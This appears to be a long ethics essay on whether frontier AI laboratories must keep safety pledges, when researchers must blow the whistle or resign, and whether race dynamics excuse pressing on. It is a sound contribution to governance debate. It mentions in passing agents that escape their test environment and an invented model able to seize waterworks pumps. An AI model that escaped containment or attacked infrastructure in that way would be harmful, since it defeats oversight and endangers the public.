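Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic and xAI, accepted the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. The companies promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. Each framework was to state the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable and what the company would do to stay below it. The companies also promised not to develop or release a model at all if they could not keep the risk below that level.

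It is easy to check whether a company has published a framework. In December 2025, METR counted twelve companies that had, which left eight of the twenty without one ten months after the deadline. xAI met the deadline only with a draft that covered unspecified future models. The company promised a finished version within three months and published it in August, about three months late.

The quality of the frameworks is harder to judge. *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling et al., 2025) scored the twelve against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8 to 35 per cent, and a company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 52 per cent. The criteria are stricter than the text agreed at Seoul, so a low score does not show that a company broke its word. It is more telling that almost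 no company had set a numerical limit on the risk it would tolerate or said which capabilities would make it pause development. Without such limits, outsiders can't tell when a company must hold back a model. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped a pledge of its own to pause.

Companies also dispute what they promised to disclose. In August 2025 sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments because it had made its model Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March and published details of the safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was meeting its commitments, and it had labelled the early version experimental. The reply is weak because the risk to the public depends on what a model can do and how many people can use it, whatever its label.

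### Must a laboratory keep its safety pledges?

A laboratory has a pro tanto duty to keep a safety pledge, even if it was free not to make it. When the pledge becomes inconvenient, the laboratory must keep it or show that it has a weightier reason than convenience for not doing so. If it has such a reason, it should announce the change before acting on it, so that employees, customers and governments who relied on the pledge can respond. Many laboratories reserve the right to revise their frameworks. Using that right to replace a safeguard with a better one is consistent with the pledge, but using it to remove a safeguard just when it would apply is not, because the laboratory invited people to rely on that safeguard.

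Even with everyone's consent, how much a laboratory may drop depends on what it pledged. OpenAI could have offered the Superalignment team 10 per cent, or never created the team, so the people who received that promise could have released the company from it completely. But a laboratory has a duty to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities even before it promises to, so withdrawing that promise, however openly, does not remove the duty.

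## When must a researcher report a danger or resign, and when is that heroic?

A company bears the burden of testing its models or keeping a pledge, but an employee who reports a danger that her employer has hidden, or who resigns over it, bears the burden herself and may never work in the field again. Boot (2022), in *Whistleblowing, ethics of*, notes that employers have demoted, bullied and fired whistleblowers and that some whistleblowers have gone to prison, and asks whether whistleblowing therefore goes beyond duty.

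Whether a report is required or heroic depends partly on whom the researcher tells. Boot distinguishes reports to someone inside the organisation, to an outside supervisory authority, and to the public through the media. An internal report is rarely heroic, since it may take only one message, like the warning about an open network connection. Telling the public raises harder questions. It normally means breaking a confidence, since she has probably promised to keep her employer's secrets, and innocent colleagues may lose their jobs because of the bad publicity. These are pro tanto reasons against going public, and a reason that outweighs them may permit disclosure without requiring it.

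### De George's five conditions

Ford began selling the Pinto, a small car, in 1970. Its fuel tank sat behind the rear axle, where a rear-end collision could rupture it. In 1978, three teenagers in Indiana died from burns after a van hit their Pinto from behind. Prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide, but a jury acquitted the company in 1980. The philosopher Richard De George then wrote an article about what Ford's engineers should have done.

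Lee, in *DeGeorge's Conditions*, reproduces De George's answer, which he offered as a rule of thumb. Engineers may go public about the safety of a product if three conditions hold:

1. The product will do serious and considerable harm.
2. They have told their superiors about their concerns.
3. If their immediate superiors did not respond satisfactorily, they have exhausted the channels inside the company, including the board of directors.

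An engineer must go public only if two more conditions hold:

4. He has documents that would convince "a reasonable, impartial observer" that he is right and the company's policy is wrong.
5. He has strong evidence that publicity will in fact prevent the harm.

The conditions for permission to report protect the employer by giving it a chance to fix the problem quietly. A duty to report requires further conditions, so that an engineer doesn't have to ruin himself when he has only a hunch or when reporting would achieve nothing.

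An invented case shows how they work. An evaluator at a frontier laboratory tests whether a new model can take control of the pumps at a waterworks, and it succeeds in 7 of 20 attempts. The laboratory's published safety report omits this result, mentions only an older test that the model failed, and concludes that the model has no significant ability of this kind. Customers will get access in three weeks.

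An attack on a city's water supply would clearly be serious. The evaluator tells her team leader, then the head of safety and finally the board, and nobody corrects the report, so she may now go public.

Whether she must do so depends on her evidence and on what publicity would achieve. Her records show that the model succeeded, but an impartial observer would ask whether the laboratory had retrained it since. She should repeat the test on the version about to go on sale, and if the model still succeeds, her evidence is good. If customers will use the model only on the laboratory's computers, managers can delay or restrict it as soon as the story appears, so publicity will probably prevent the harm. If the laboratory has already let people download the model, nobody can recall the copies, but a warning would give water companies time to protect their pumps.

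On De George's account, the evaluator has a duty to disclose because she has the results of the repeated test and the model has not yet been released. She need only tell someone who could act on the information, such as a regulator or the water companies, and doesn't have to publish the method of attack.

Requiring a researcher to exhaust every internal channel first is too strict when the danger is close or the channels are hostile. A board may not meet for a month. In 2014 the social worker Germaine Clarno helped expose secret lists that hid delays in treating American veterans. *Supererogation in Social Work* (Bibus, 2015) reports her account that she went public because staff who had complained internally were harassed and punished. Kenyon, in *Repercussions and responsibility*, adds that senior people with good reputations can complain to managers much more safely than others can. A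 junior employee who complains internally may only give the company time to silence her.

The fifth condition is also too strict. A disclosure with a 20 per cent chance of preventing 500 deaths saves 100 lives on average, as many as one that is certain to prevent 100 deaths, but only the certain one satisfies De George's wording. A reasonable chance of preventing a grave harm should be enough, just as a credible danger is enough to require precautions.

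### Davis's three paradoxes

Davis (1996), in *Some Paradoxes of Whistleblowing*, argued that accounts like De George's, which he called the standard theory, do not fit the facts of whistleblowing. His test case is Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets for the space shuttle *Challenger*. On the night before the launch in January 1986, Boisjoly and other engineers warned that cold weather could make the boosters' rubber seals fail. Managers overruled them, and all seven people aboard died when the shuttle broke apart. Boisjoly later told a presidential commission what had happened.

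Davis's *paradox of burden* concerns the harm that whistleblowers suffer. The standard theory, as Ethics Sage's *when should you blow the whistle* summarises it, rests on a duty to prevent serious harm to others when one can do so with little harm to oneself. If the duty applies only then, hardly any real whistleblower had it, because whistleblowers rarely escape with little harm. According to Santa Clara University's *occidental engineering case study part 7*, people at Thiokol treated Boisjoly as a traitor, and the company eventually put him on permanent leave.

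The *paradox of missing harm* arises because many whistleblowers reveal something other than a threatened injury. When Boisjoly testified, the astronauts were already dead, but he could still prevent a false official record. Falsifying such a record is harmful in a sense, but the harm isn't much like the injuries from a petrol tank that catches fire.

The third mismatch is the *paradox of failure*. Under the standard theory, people have a duty to disclose a danger only if they have good reason to think that disclosure will prevent the harm. But whistleblowers seldom prevent the harm, and often have little reason to expect to. The theory therefore implies that most of the people the public admires for doing their duty had no such duty.

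Davis proposed that the duty comes from complicity, that is, from the employee's own part in the wrong. Kenyon lists six conditions under which his theory requires someone to blow the whistle. Put in terms of an employee, they are roughly these:

1. She learned of the wrong through her involvement in the organisation.
2. She belongs to the organisation voluntarily.
3. She believes that what it is doing is morally wrong.
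4. She believes that her work contributes to the wrong, which will probably continue unless she reports it.
5. She has good grounds for these beliefs about the wrong and her part in it.
6. Those beliefs are true.

The theory handles the paradoxes well. People must usually give up more to avoid taking part in a wrong than to stop someone else's, so a heavy burden does not cancel the duty. The wrong can be a deception, so the duty can hold even when there is no injury left to prevent. An employee who speaks out stops helping to deceive people, even if the company keeps doing harm.

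In the invented case, readers of the safety report will assume the laboratory's evaluators found nothing alarming. The evaluator's silence helps sustain that belief, so on Davis's theory she has a duty to correct it, even if she expects the laboratory to release the model anyway.

Kline (2006), in *On complicity theory*, defends the older view. He thinks the paradoxes come from misunderstanding it or from misreading cases such as *Challenger* and the Pinto. A defender of De George might argue that Boisjoly's testimony did concern a future harm, because a false account of why one shuttle exploded endangers the crew of the next. And if most whistleblowers had little hope of success, the defender can conclude that they did more than they had to, which is no contradiction.

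Kline's main objection to complicity theory is that it doesn't explain why governments and the public encourage and protect whistleblowers. Disclosure can damage a company's reputation, destroy jobs and wipe out shareholders' money. If its only purpose were to keep an employee's conscience clean, it is hard to see why everyone else should accept these losses. They accept them because disclosure protects people. So avoiding complicity can't be the only reason to report a danger, though it may still be one.

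### A colleague who did not work on the model

The two theories disagree most clearly about a bystander. Suppose a speech-recognition researcher at the same laboratory finds the missing result in a shared folder. She has done no work on the dangerous model or the report. De George's conditions don't include an engineer's part in the wrong, so she may have the same duty as the evaluator. Under Davis's theory, she has no such duty because her work doesn't contribute to the deception.

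The table assumes that each person has proof and has already tried the internal channels.

| Person | De George | Davis |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator, when disclosure would stop the release | Must disclose | Must disclose |
| Evaluator, when disclosure would change nothing | May disclose | Must disclose |
| Speech researcher, when disclosure would stop the release | Must disclose | No duty from complicity |

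The bystander here is still an employee, as nearly all whistleblowers are. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found that the whistleblowers worked for the organisation at fault in at least 90 per cent of its cases. But an employee does not necessarily contribute to everything the company does.

Keeping silent about a wrong can sometimes amount to contributing to it. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos. Several scientists outside his team had known about the plan and kept quiet. *Making sense of it all* argues that they not only failed to report the experiment but may also share responsibility for it. It relies on Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin's account of complicity, in which a person can be complicit by knowingly contributing to a wrong, even without sharing its purpose. According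 to *Do Doctors Have a Responsibility to Challenge the Distorting Influence of Commerce*, Lepora and Goodin measure the degree of complicity by factors such as how voluntary and how central the contribution was, whether the person can reverse it, and how far she shares the wrongdoer's aims.

The evaluator scores high on most of these measures, because her work is central to the report and she can still correct it. The speech researcher scores close to zero if she has only opened a file. If a manager asks her to keep the result secret and she agrees, she begins to contribute, because the laboratory can now rely on her silence.

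Even without complicity, she has a duty to help, because she knows something that people outside the laboratory don't and many lives may depend on it. If she can alert a regulator in confidence, she is in much the same position as Singer's man at the pond. So a researcher may have a duty to disclose because she is complicit, because she can prevent serious harm, or both. Boot (2019), in *Obligatory whistleblowing*, argues that complicity obliges civil servants who know of government wrongdoing to blow the whistle. If the same reasoning applies to laboratories, the evaluator has a stronger duty than the speech researcher and must accept a larger loss to fulfil it.

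### Must engineers be moral heroes?

De George worried about a new and growing myth of the engineer as moral hero. In his view, engineers in large corporations have an important role, but it isn't usually to set policy or decide which risks are acceptable. An engineer who has told the managers what they need to know has therefore usually done her part. He does not expect her to sacrifice her career whenever she thinks they have made a bad decision.

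Kenneth Alpern replied in 1983 that the ordinary duty of care, without any appeal to heroism, requires engineers to be willing to make sacrifices to reduce the danger. He argued that engineers can do more harm than most people, so they must take proportionately more care, even if that means losing a promotion or a job.

Alpern argued that engineers are still responsible when managers make the decisions, because a dangerous product needs a design as well as a decision to sell it. If the engineers had refused to submit a design that they had good reason to think dangerous, nobody could have built it. He also thought that society should support engineers who refuse, through regulation, legal remedies and professional associations prepared to censure, boycott or strike.

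Alpern is right that an engineer can't excuse contributing to a serious harm by pointing to her salary, just as a lorry driver can't excuse driving with faulty brakes by saying he did it to keep his job. But his argument mainly supports refusing to take part, which an engineer can do without going to the press. The evaluator can decline to sign the report. She has to do more if her earlier work is already misleading people, because refusing further work won't correct it. De George's caution makes more sense for engineers who had no part in the danger, since they are helping to stop other people's wrongdoing.

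The loss also varies between people, since losing a job is a disaster for some and an inconvenience for others. The standard teaching in social work, as Bibus describes it, is that nobody has to risk her life, well-being or employment to help others, which is too simple because it ignores this difference. Kenyon proposes that the duty to blow the whistle should grow with a person's privilege, since people with more security in society and at work are likely to suffer less for speaking out. A chief scientist with $20 million in shares and offers from three rivals can afford to lose his job. A contractor whose visa depends on her employer may have to leave the country if she loses her job. If both have the same evidence, he may have a duty to go public, while she may do enough by telling him or sending an anonymous report.

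Reporting a danger is sometimes brave but unwise. *How should researchers cope with the ethical demands of discovering research misconduct* discusses researchers who thought reporting a colleague would be risky and achieve little. Reporting in such a case would be supererogatory and praiseworthy, but it might do more harm than good. The paper draws on the philosopher Christine Swanton, who warns against trying to be "virtuous beyond your strength". An employee who discloses a danger with weak evidence may lose her job and make it easier for the company to dismiss the next warning.

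### Why do heroes say they had no choice?

People who take great risks often deny that they did anything optional, as Magda Trocmé did. Archer gives other examples in *Heroic Supererogation*. John Weidner, who helped Jews escape from the Nazis, said, "I did my duty. That is all." Raoul Wallenberg, who risked his life to save Hungarian Jews, admitted that he was sometimes frightened but said, "I have no choice." If such people understand morality better than most, others may have underestimated what duty requires.

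Archer describes four ways to explain what the heroes say. Some philosophers think the heroes are right that their acts were duties. Others think the heroes are mistaken, either because they are modest or because they identify so closely with their moral aims that they no longer notice a sacrifice. A third explanation is that the heroes mean they could not, given who they are, have brought themselves to do anything else. Bernard Williams called this a moral incapacity, which is different from a duty. Finally, the act may be a duty for the hero but optional for other people, perhaps because the hero knew more.

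Moral incapacity best explains Wallenberg's words. He went on to say that he could never return to Stockholm without knowing that he had done everything in his power. He was describing what he could live with, which implies nothing about what another diplomat had to do. In the same way, a mother can say that she couldn't possibly miss her daughter's concert without implying that every parent who misses one does wrong.

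The explanation based on knowledge is also useful, especially in AI. A researcher who has seen the missing result may have a duty to report it even if her neighbour does not. But this duty comes from what she knows and can do, not from feeling that she must report it. She may have the same duty without that feeling, and people who feel it strongly may be wrong about the danger.

Bibus is attracted to Andrew Flescher's more demanding view that people have a duty to improve morally, and that as they improve, acts that were once beyond duty become duties. This would make the best people the easiest to blame. It also seems to give an advantage to someone who cares less, as Horton's account of the collapsing building does. People may have a duty to become braver, but it doesn't follow that a brave researcher wrongs anyone by refusing a sacrifice that a timid colleague is allowed to refuse.

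Archer also explains why such testimony is a problem for the view that heroic acts are optional because they require sacrifice. Many of the people who rescued Jews said that they could not have forgiven themselves for standing by, and many felt a deep satisfaction afterwards. The rescuers may therefore have made no sacrifice overall, which is the same difficulty Benn met with the soup kitchen. A more sensible approach is to ask what others could fairly demand. The rescuers risked torture and death, and nobody was entitled to demand that of them, however bad they would have felt about doing nothing.

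### What AI researchers have done

In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of frontier AI laboratories, most from OpenAI and six anonymous, published an open letter titled "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cites the letter in its discussion of whistleblowers. The signatories complained that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They also said that ordinary whistleblower laws mainly cover illegal acts, while many of the dangers that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

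The letter's signatories partly agreed with De George. They accepted that employees should use an adequate internal process first, once one exists, but said that until then employees should be free to go to the public. This sensibly corrects his third condition, which employees cannot meet if they have no internal channel to exhaust.

The signatories claimed a right to warn, not a duty. But if a disclosure is optional because of what employees would likely lose by making it, protecting them from that loss can make it a duty. An evaluator who could alert a regulator without risking her job would have little excuse for keeping quiet.

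One of the signatories, Daniel Kokotajlo, had left OpenAI in April 2024 because he had lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly as its systems approached human-level ability. OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that the shares made up about 85 per cent of his family's wealth. When the practice became public in May, OpenAI said it would not take back anyone's shares and released former employees from the agreements.

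Kokotajlo's refusal to sign was supererogatory. He was not hiding knowledge of a particular danger, and he could have signed and worked quietly on something else. Nobody could have demanded that he risk most of his family's savings to remain free to criticise. But an employee who already knows of a hidden danger should not sign, because a promise of silence would stop her from doing what she owes to others.

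Others left for different reasons. Jan Leike, who had led the Superalignment team, left after a long disagreement about OpenAI's priorities and soon joined Anthropic to continue his research. Miles Brundage, who had helped write the paper on responsible development, left OpenAI in October 2024, partly so that he could publish more freely. Neither had to give up his career to leave.

The best-known resignation of 2026 is Jacob Coxon's. Coxon, a 27-year-old mathematician, had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of data. International Business Times' *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits, Warning AI Builders Fear It Could Kill Us* reports that he resigned from Anthropic in September and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" in a race towards superintelligence. He said that many people at OpenAI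 had not fully grasped what was at stake, and that people at Anthropic had, but believed they must win the race because nobody else would act responsibly. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares would have vested.

Coxon is not a whistleblower like the invented evaluator, because he revealed no particular hidden fault in a model. He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would lead it to do. He also described fears that he said senior researchers expressed more openly in private than in public. De George's fourth condition, which requires documents, hardly applies to a warning like this.

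Complicity explains his decision better. He said, "I thought I can't be part of this anymore," which refers to his own contribution and also illustrates the moral necessity that Archer discusses. Pretraining makes models more capable, so if he was right about the danger, he was helping to create it. His words show how strongly he felt, but whether he had a duty to stop depends on whether he was right.

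Some of his former colleagues largely agreed about the danger and stayed. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied publicly that Coxon was correct about what the staff believed. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade above 10 per cent, and said that Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. LBC's *'They're gambling with our lives'* reports that Samuel Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising advanced models, recommended Coxon's posts and added his own account of the risks, writing in a personal capacity. So employees can sometimes warn the public without resigning, though a junior researcher can't assume her employer will be as tolerant.

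### Leaving or working from within

Researchers who stay can see problems early, run tests that outsiders can't, and argue with executives before a decision is final. If everyone who worries about safety leaves, the people who worry least will make the decisions. In *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, Chiodo (2026) ranks levels of ethical engagement and puts "taking a seat at the tables of power" above speaking out to other mathematicians.

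This argument is easy to abuse, because it appeals most to people who want to keep their salaries. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that an organisation can make a dissenter harmless by giving him a recognised role. The dissenter's colleagues listen politely, feel they have considered every view and carry on as before. Safety researchers may also make a dangerous laboratory look more trustworthy, which helps it to recruit staff and reassure politicians. Some critics of the industry think safety researchers do little else, but this is unfair to those whose tests have changed or delayed a release.

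The history of the atomic bomb gives little support to either those who favor resigning or those who favor staying to argue from within. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project in late 1944, after learning that Germany had given up its own attempt, and his departure did not slow the work. Many of those who stayed planned to argue about the bomb's use later. In July 1945, seventy of the project's scientists signed a petition asking President Truman not to use it unless Japan had first refused publicly stated terms. The petition did not reach Truman before the bombing of Hiroshima.

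Employees have more influence when they act together. In 2018 about 4,000 people at Google signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the American military, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and promised not to build AI for weapons, though it dropped that promise in 2025. In November 2023 more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless the board brought back Sam Altman, whom it had just fired. He returned within days. This shows how much a credible threat to resign can achieve, but the staff also had money at stake, so they might not do the same for safety.

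Someone who stays for the sake of influence should compare that influence with the harm her job does. Suppose a capability researcher thinks she has a 10 per cent chance of persuading her laboratory to adopt a safeguard that would cut the risk of a catastrophe from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. On average, her influence lowers the risk by 0.1 percentage points. Staying therefore raises the risk overall if her own work adds 0.2 points, but lowers it if her work adds only 0.05. The comparison would change if someone else would do the same work after she left.

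Nobody can measure these quantities precisely, but she can check whether she has any influence at all. Before deciding to stay, she could write down what she expects to change within a year and what would make her leave. If none of it has changed by then, she has lost her best reason for staying. A safety researcher has an easier decision, because her daily work is meant to reduce the risk and may do so even if the executives never take her advice.

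Resigning is therefore optional for most researchers at a frontier laboratory. It becomes a duty when it is the only way to avoid doing something seriously wrong. If managers order the evaluator to sign the misleading report, she must refuse, but she can stay unless they dismiss her. A capability researcher who has good reason to believe that her work adds to an intolerable risk must stop doing that work. She can move to a safety team if the laboratory will let her, and must resign if it won't. Losing unvested shares is a real loss, but too small to justify endangering other people's lives.

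Resigning does not fulfill the duty to report. If the evaluator leaves quietly while the missing result is still secret, the waterworks is in as much danger as before, and she is still one of the few people who know.

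## Are researchers and laboratories excused when others would press on anyway?

People who do risky work often say that if they held back, someone less careful would go ahead. A capability researcher may say it about her job, and a laboratory about its next release. They are often right about what others would do. But people use this defence to make three separate claims:

- *Restraint achieves nothing.* The same harm will happen whoever does the work.
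- *Restraint makes things worse.* Careful people will lose their place to careless ones.
- *Restraint costs too much.* It would do some good, but at a price that nobody may demand.

Researchers who argue that holding back would require too great a sacrifice concede that it would do some good, so their argument can usually show only that an extra effort is optional. The claims that restraint is useless or harmful are stronger, because if they were true there might be no duty to hold back in the first place.

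### Would someone else do her job?

In 1973 Bernard Williams described a chemist called George, who has a family to support and can't find work. An older colleague can get him a job at a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to a man who has no scruples and will pursue the research with more zeal. Anyone who cares only about results will tell George to accept. Williams thought this advice ignored the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what other people do.

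Unlike George, a researcher at a frontier laboratory usually doesn't know who would replace her, and her departure may set off a chain of moves. Suppose she leaves to teach mathematics. The laboratory hires an engineer from a rival, and the rival replaces the engineer with a graduate who would otherwise have gone into finance. Both companies have a full staff again, but the field now has a beginner in place of an expert. This hardly slows the work if hundreds of equally good people want her job, but if only a few dozen people in the world can do it, the laboratory's work will be slower for some time. The claim that somebody else would do the work just as well is therefore most believable for junior posts and least believable for the people who add most to the danger.

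A researcher's likely replacement can still affect the case for staying. Take the capability researcher whose own work adds 0.2 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, while her influence on her managers removes 0.1. If nobody replaced her, leaving would lower the risk by 0.1 points. But if her successor would add 0.15 points and have no influence, leaving would raise the risk by 0.05. She should apply the same reasoning to safety jobs, which someone else might also have taken. Researchers who think they are replaceable only when their work is dangerous are probably flattering themselves.

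Even if a researcher's departure would change nothing, it doesn't follow that she may take part. Derek Parfit argued in 1984 that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if that act makes no difference by itself. Otherwise ten engineers could approve a lethal product, each correctly predicting that the other nine would approve it anyway, and none of them would have done wrong. So to justify staying, a researcher who is adding to an intolerable risk needs evidence that she prevents more harm by staying than she helps to cause, not just evidence that she is replaceable.

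Replaceability does not excuse careless work. An engineer who leaves an agent's network connection open can't defend herself by saying that her colleagues would have left it open too.

### Would a rival release the same model?

A laboratory can reduce the danger by holding back a model even if a rival releases its own, because the rival's model doesn't replace the one held back and the risks from several models often add up. Suppose two laboratories each have a model with an independent 2 per cent chance of causing a disaster. If both release, the chance of at least one disaster is just under 4 per cent. If only the rival releases, the chance is 2 per cent, so holding back removes about half of the danger.

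Restraint can be useless when a rival has already created the danger. If anyone can download a model that writes convincing fraudulent letters, a second model with the same ability adds little danger. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised first to confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall danger. These conditions are sensible, but a laboratory can't meet them by predicting that a rival will release a dangerous model next month. If it releases its own model first because of that prediction, it has created the danger itself. A rival's model also doesn't excuse a laboratory from guarding against dangers specific to its own, such as agents that escape from their test environment.

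The claim that restraint makes things worse usually depends on who would lead the industry. In June 2026 Anthropic said that a pause by one company would have limited impact and would mainly shift leadership, according to Reuters' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a hopeful version of the argument, a "Race to the Top" in which a successful and careful company makes its rivals more careful. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that, almost without fail, those companies become much more interested in the practice once a few recruits have done so.

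This is a plausible way for one company to influence another, though the evidence is Amodei's own account. He also admits that a company has more influence when it leads, and that leading speeds up the field. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. If even the best practices are far from adequate, as he believes, the improvement in safety practices does not make up for the faster race to superintelligence.

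The excuse is also suspect because every laboratory can believe that it is the careful one. If three laboratories each press on because each believes the other two are less responsible, at least two of them are mistaken. Askell and colleagues note that the winner of such a race might even consider its own system worse than no system at all, and release it only because it thought a rival's would be worse.

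A laboratory has no duty to wait if waiting would cause more harm than it prevents, because the purpose of waiting is to reduce harm. But the laboratory has to show which rival would do the harm and how its own release would stop that rival. A general fear of falling behind isn't enough, particularly when the delay would last only a few weeks.

### Two laboratories and one race

Askell and colleagues call the laboratories' position a collective action problem, in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each thinks it is in its own interest not to. Cooperating here means maintaining an acceptable level of investment in responsible development, and the companies can still compete in everything else. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls the problem a prisoner's dilemma, the traditional name for the two-player version.

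One company cuts its spending on safety to move faster, which improves its expected place in the race and worsens everyone else's. The others then cut their own safety spending to catch up. The companies end up in roughly the same order as before, but with more dangerous products.

Suppose Laboratories A and B each have a new model and could spend two more months making it safer. The figures are invented, and the numbers of deaths are averages.

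| Choice | A's profit | B's profit | Deaths from early release |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Both wait | $6 billion | $6 billion | 0 |
| Only A waits | $1 billion | $8 billion | 100 |
| Only B waits | $8 billion | $1 billion | 100 |
| Neither waits | $3 billion | $3 billion | 200 |

If B waits, A earns $8 billion by releasing at once and $6 billion by waiting. If B releases at once, A earns $3 billion by doing the same and $1 billion by waiting. Either way, A gains $2 billion by not waiting, and so does B. If both follow their own interest and release at once, each earns $3 billion instead of the $6 billion it would have earned if both had waited, and 200 people die.

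If A waited alone, it would lose $2 billion to prevent 100 deaths, or $20 million for each life. American regulators commonly value a life at somewhat more than $10 million when judging whether a safety rule is worth its cost, so A can argue that waiting alone is more than anyone may demand. Hand's formula would give this argument less support if it counted costs to everybody, because B gains much of what A loses. But it seems fair to let A count its own loss, since a company that always gave up its market to less careful rivals would soon have none left.

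Laboratory A can't use the same argument to refuse to negotiate. If both laboratories wait, each earns $3 billion more than if neither does, and nobody dies. Even if talks cost each laboratory $50 million and had only a 10 per cent chance of success, they would on average be worth $300 million to each and save 20 lives. Both laboratories therefore have a duty to seek an agreement, although neither has a duty to wait alone.

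This result depends on the size of the danger. If each early release would kill 1,000 people on average, waiting would cost A $2 million per life saved, and A would have to wait whatever B did. In Hand's formula, competition increases the burden of a precaution without making the harm smaller or less likely. It can make a borderline duty optional, but not a duty to prevent something much worse than a lost lead.

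### What would make both of them wait?

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more likely. Each corresponds to something in the example.

| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Each expects the other to cooperate | A's estimate of the chance that B will wait |
| Shared upside | Both gain a lot if both cooperate | $6 billion each |
| Low exposure | A company that cooperates alone loses little | $1 billion instead of $3 billion |
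| Low advantage | A company that takes advantage of the other gains little | $8 billion instead of $6 billion |
| Shared downside | Both do badly if neither cooperates | Only $3 billion each |

Trust alone wouldn't help A and B, because A does better by releasing early even if it is certain that B will wait. But suppose they sign a contract under which a laboratory that releases early while the other waits must pay a $3 billion penalty to a public fund. That laboratory would then earn $5 billion, less than the $6 billion it would earn if both waited. A would now do better by waiting if it thought the chance of B waiting was more than two-thirds. If loyal customers also raised the earnings of a laboratory that waits alone from $1 billion to $2 billion, that threshold would fall to 50 per cent.

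In older industries, outsiders usually change companies' incentives. Askell and colleagues suggest that drug companies don't race to the bottom on safety because regulators, courts and customers penalise them for failures. In a review summarised in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)*, Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum group the proposed solutions for AI into government regulation, private markets and self-organisation by the community.

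People rightly distrust agreements between competitors. A price war is also a collective action problem, as Askell and colleagues point out, but customers benefit from it. Two laboratories that secretly agreed to delay their models might be protecting the public or just their profits, and competition law may forbid the agreement in either case. The duty to seek an agreement therefore includes seeking it openly and asking governments for permission or for a rule.

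The analysis also assumes that being first is valuable. Askell and colleagues say that this may not be true of AI, since companies that enter a market later can learn from the leader's research and mistakes. If a company loses little by arriving second, it also loses little by waiting, and the excuse has little force.

### Anthropic's clause about competitors

Anthropic's safety framework now addresses the company's competitors. In *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), Anthropic still described the policy as a public commitment "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without measures that kept the risks acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect on 24 February, has an appendix headed "Commitments Related to Competitors". Semafor (2026), in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, reported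 that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The appendix remained in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Anthropic (2026) said when it announced the change that it had learned much in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted its decisions to be more transparent and accountable. The new version separates Anthropic's recommendations for the whole industry from its own plans, and provides for regular reports on the risks of its models, with some outside review. The older commitment was also less firm than it sounded, because Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had warned that it might drop important commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones.

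GovAI, a research centre that studies AI governance, gives a mixed verdict in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It thinks being honest about constraints is better than keeping commitments that a company won't follow in practice. It welcomes the reports, although they still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. It worries most that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adequate replacements.

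The clause is reasonable for precautions that go beyond the duty of care. Laboratory A could fairly promise to wait two months if B does, and such a promise may even help bring about an agreement. But if the company has good reason to think its model could cause a catastrophe, the clause is not reasonable, because knowing that a competitor was close behind does not make the people at risk any safer.

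A condition that depends on having a significant lead may also rarely apply. Amodei himself says that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If a few months isn't a significant lead, Anthropic will almost never have to pause under the clause. And if every laboratory adopted a similar clause, they could all press on without breaking their policies. Conditional promises work only if somebody can check whether the others have met the condition.

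### Asking for a way to slow down

On 28 July 2026, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading laboratories published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). The first signatories included chief executives and chief scientists. By the next day, more than 1,200 people had signed (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, which reprints the text, reports that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement.

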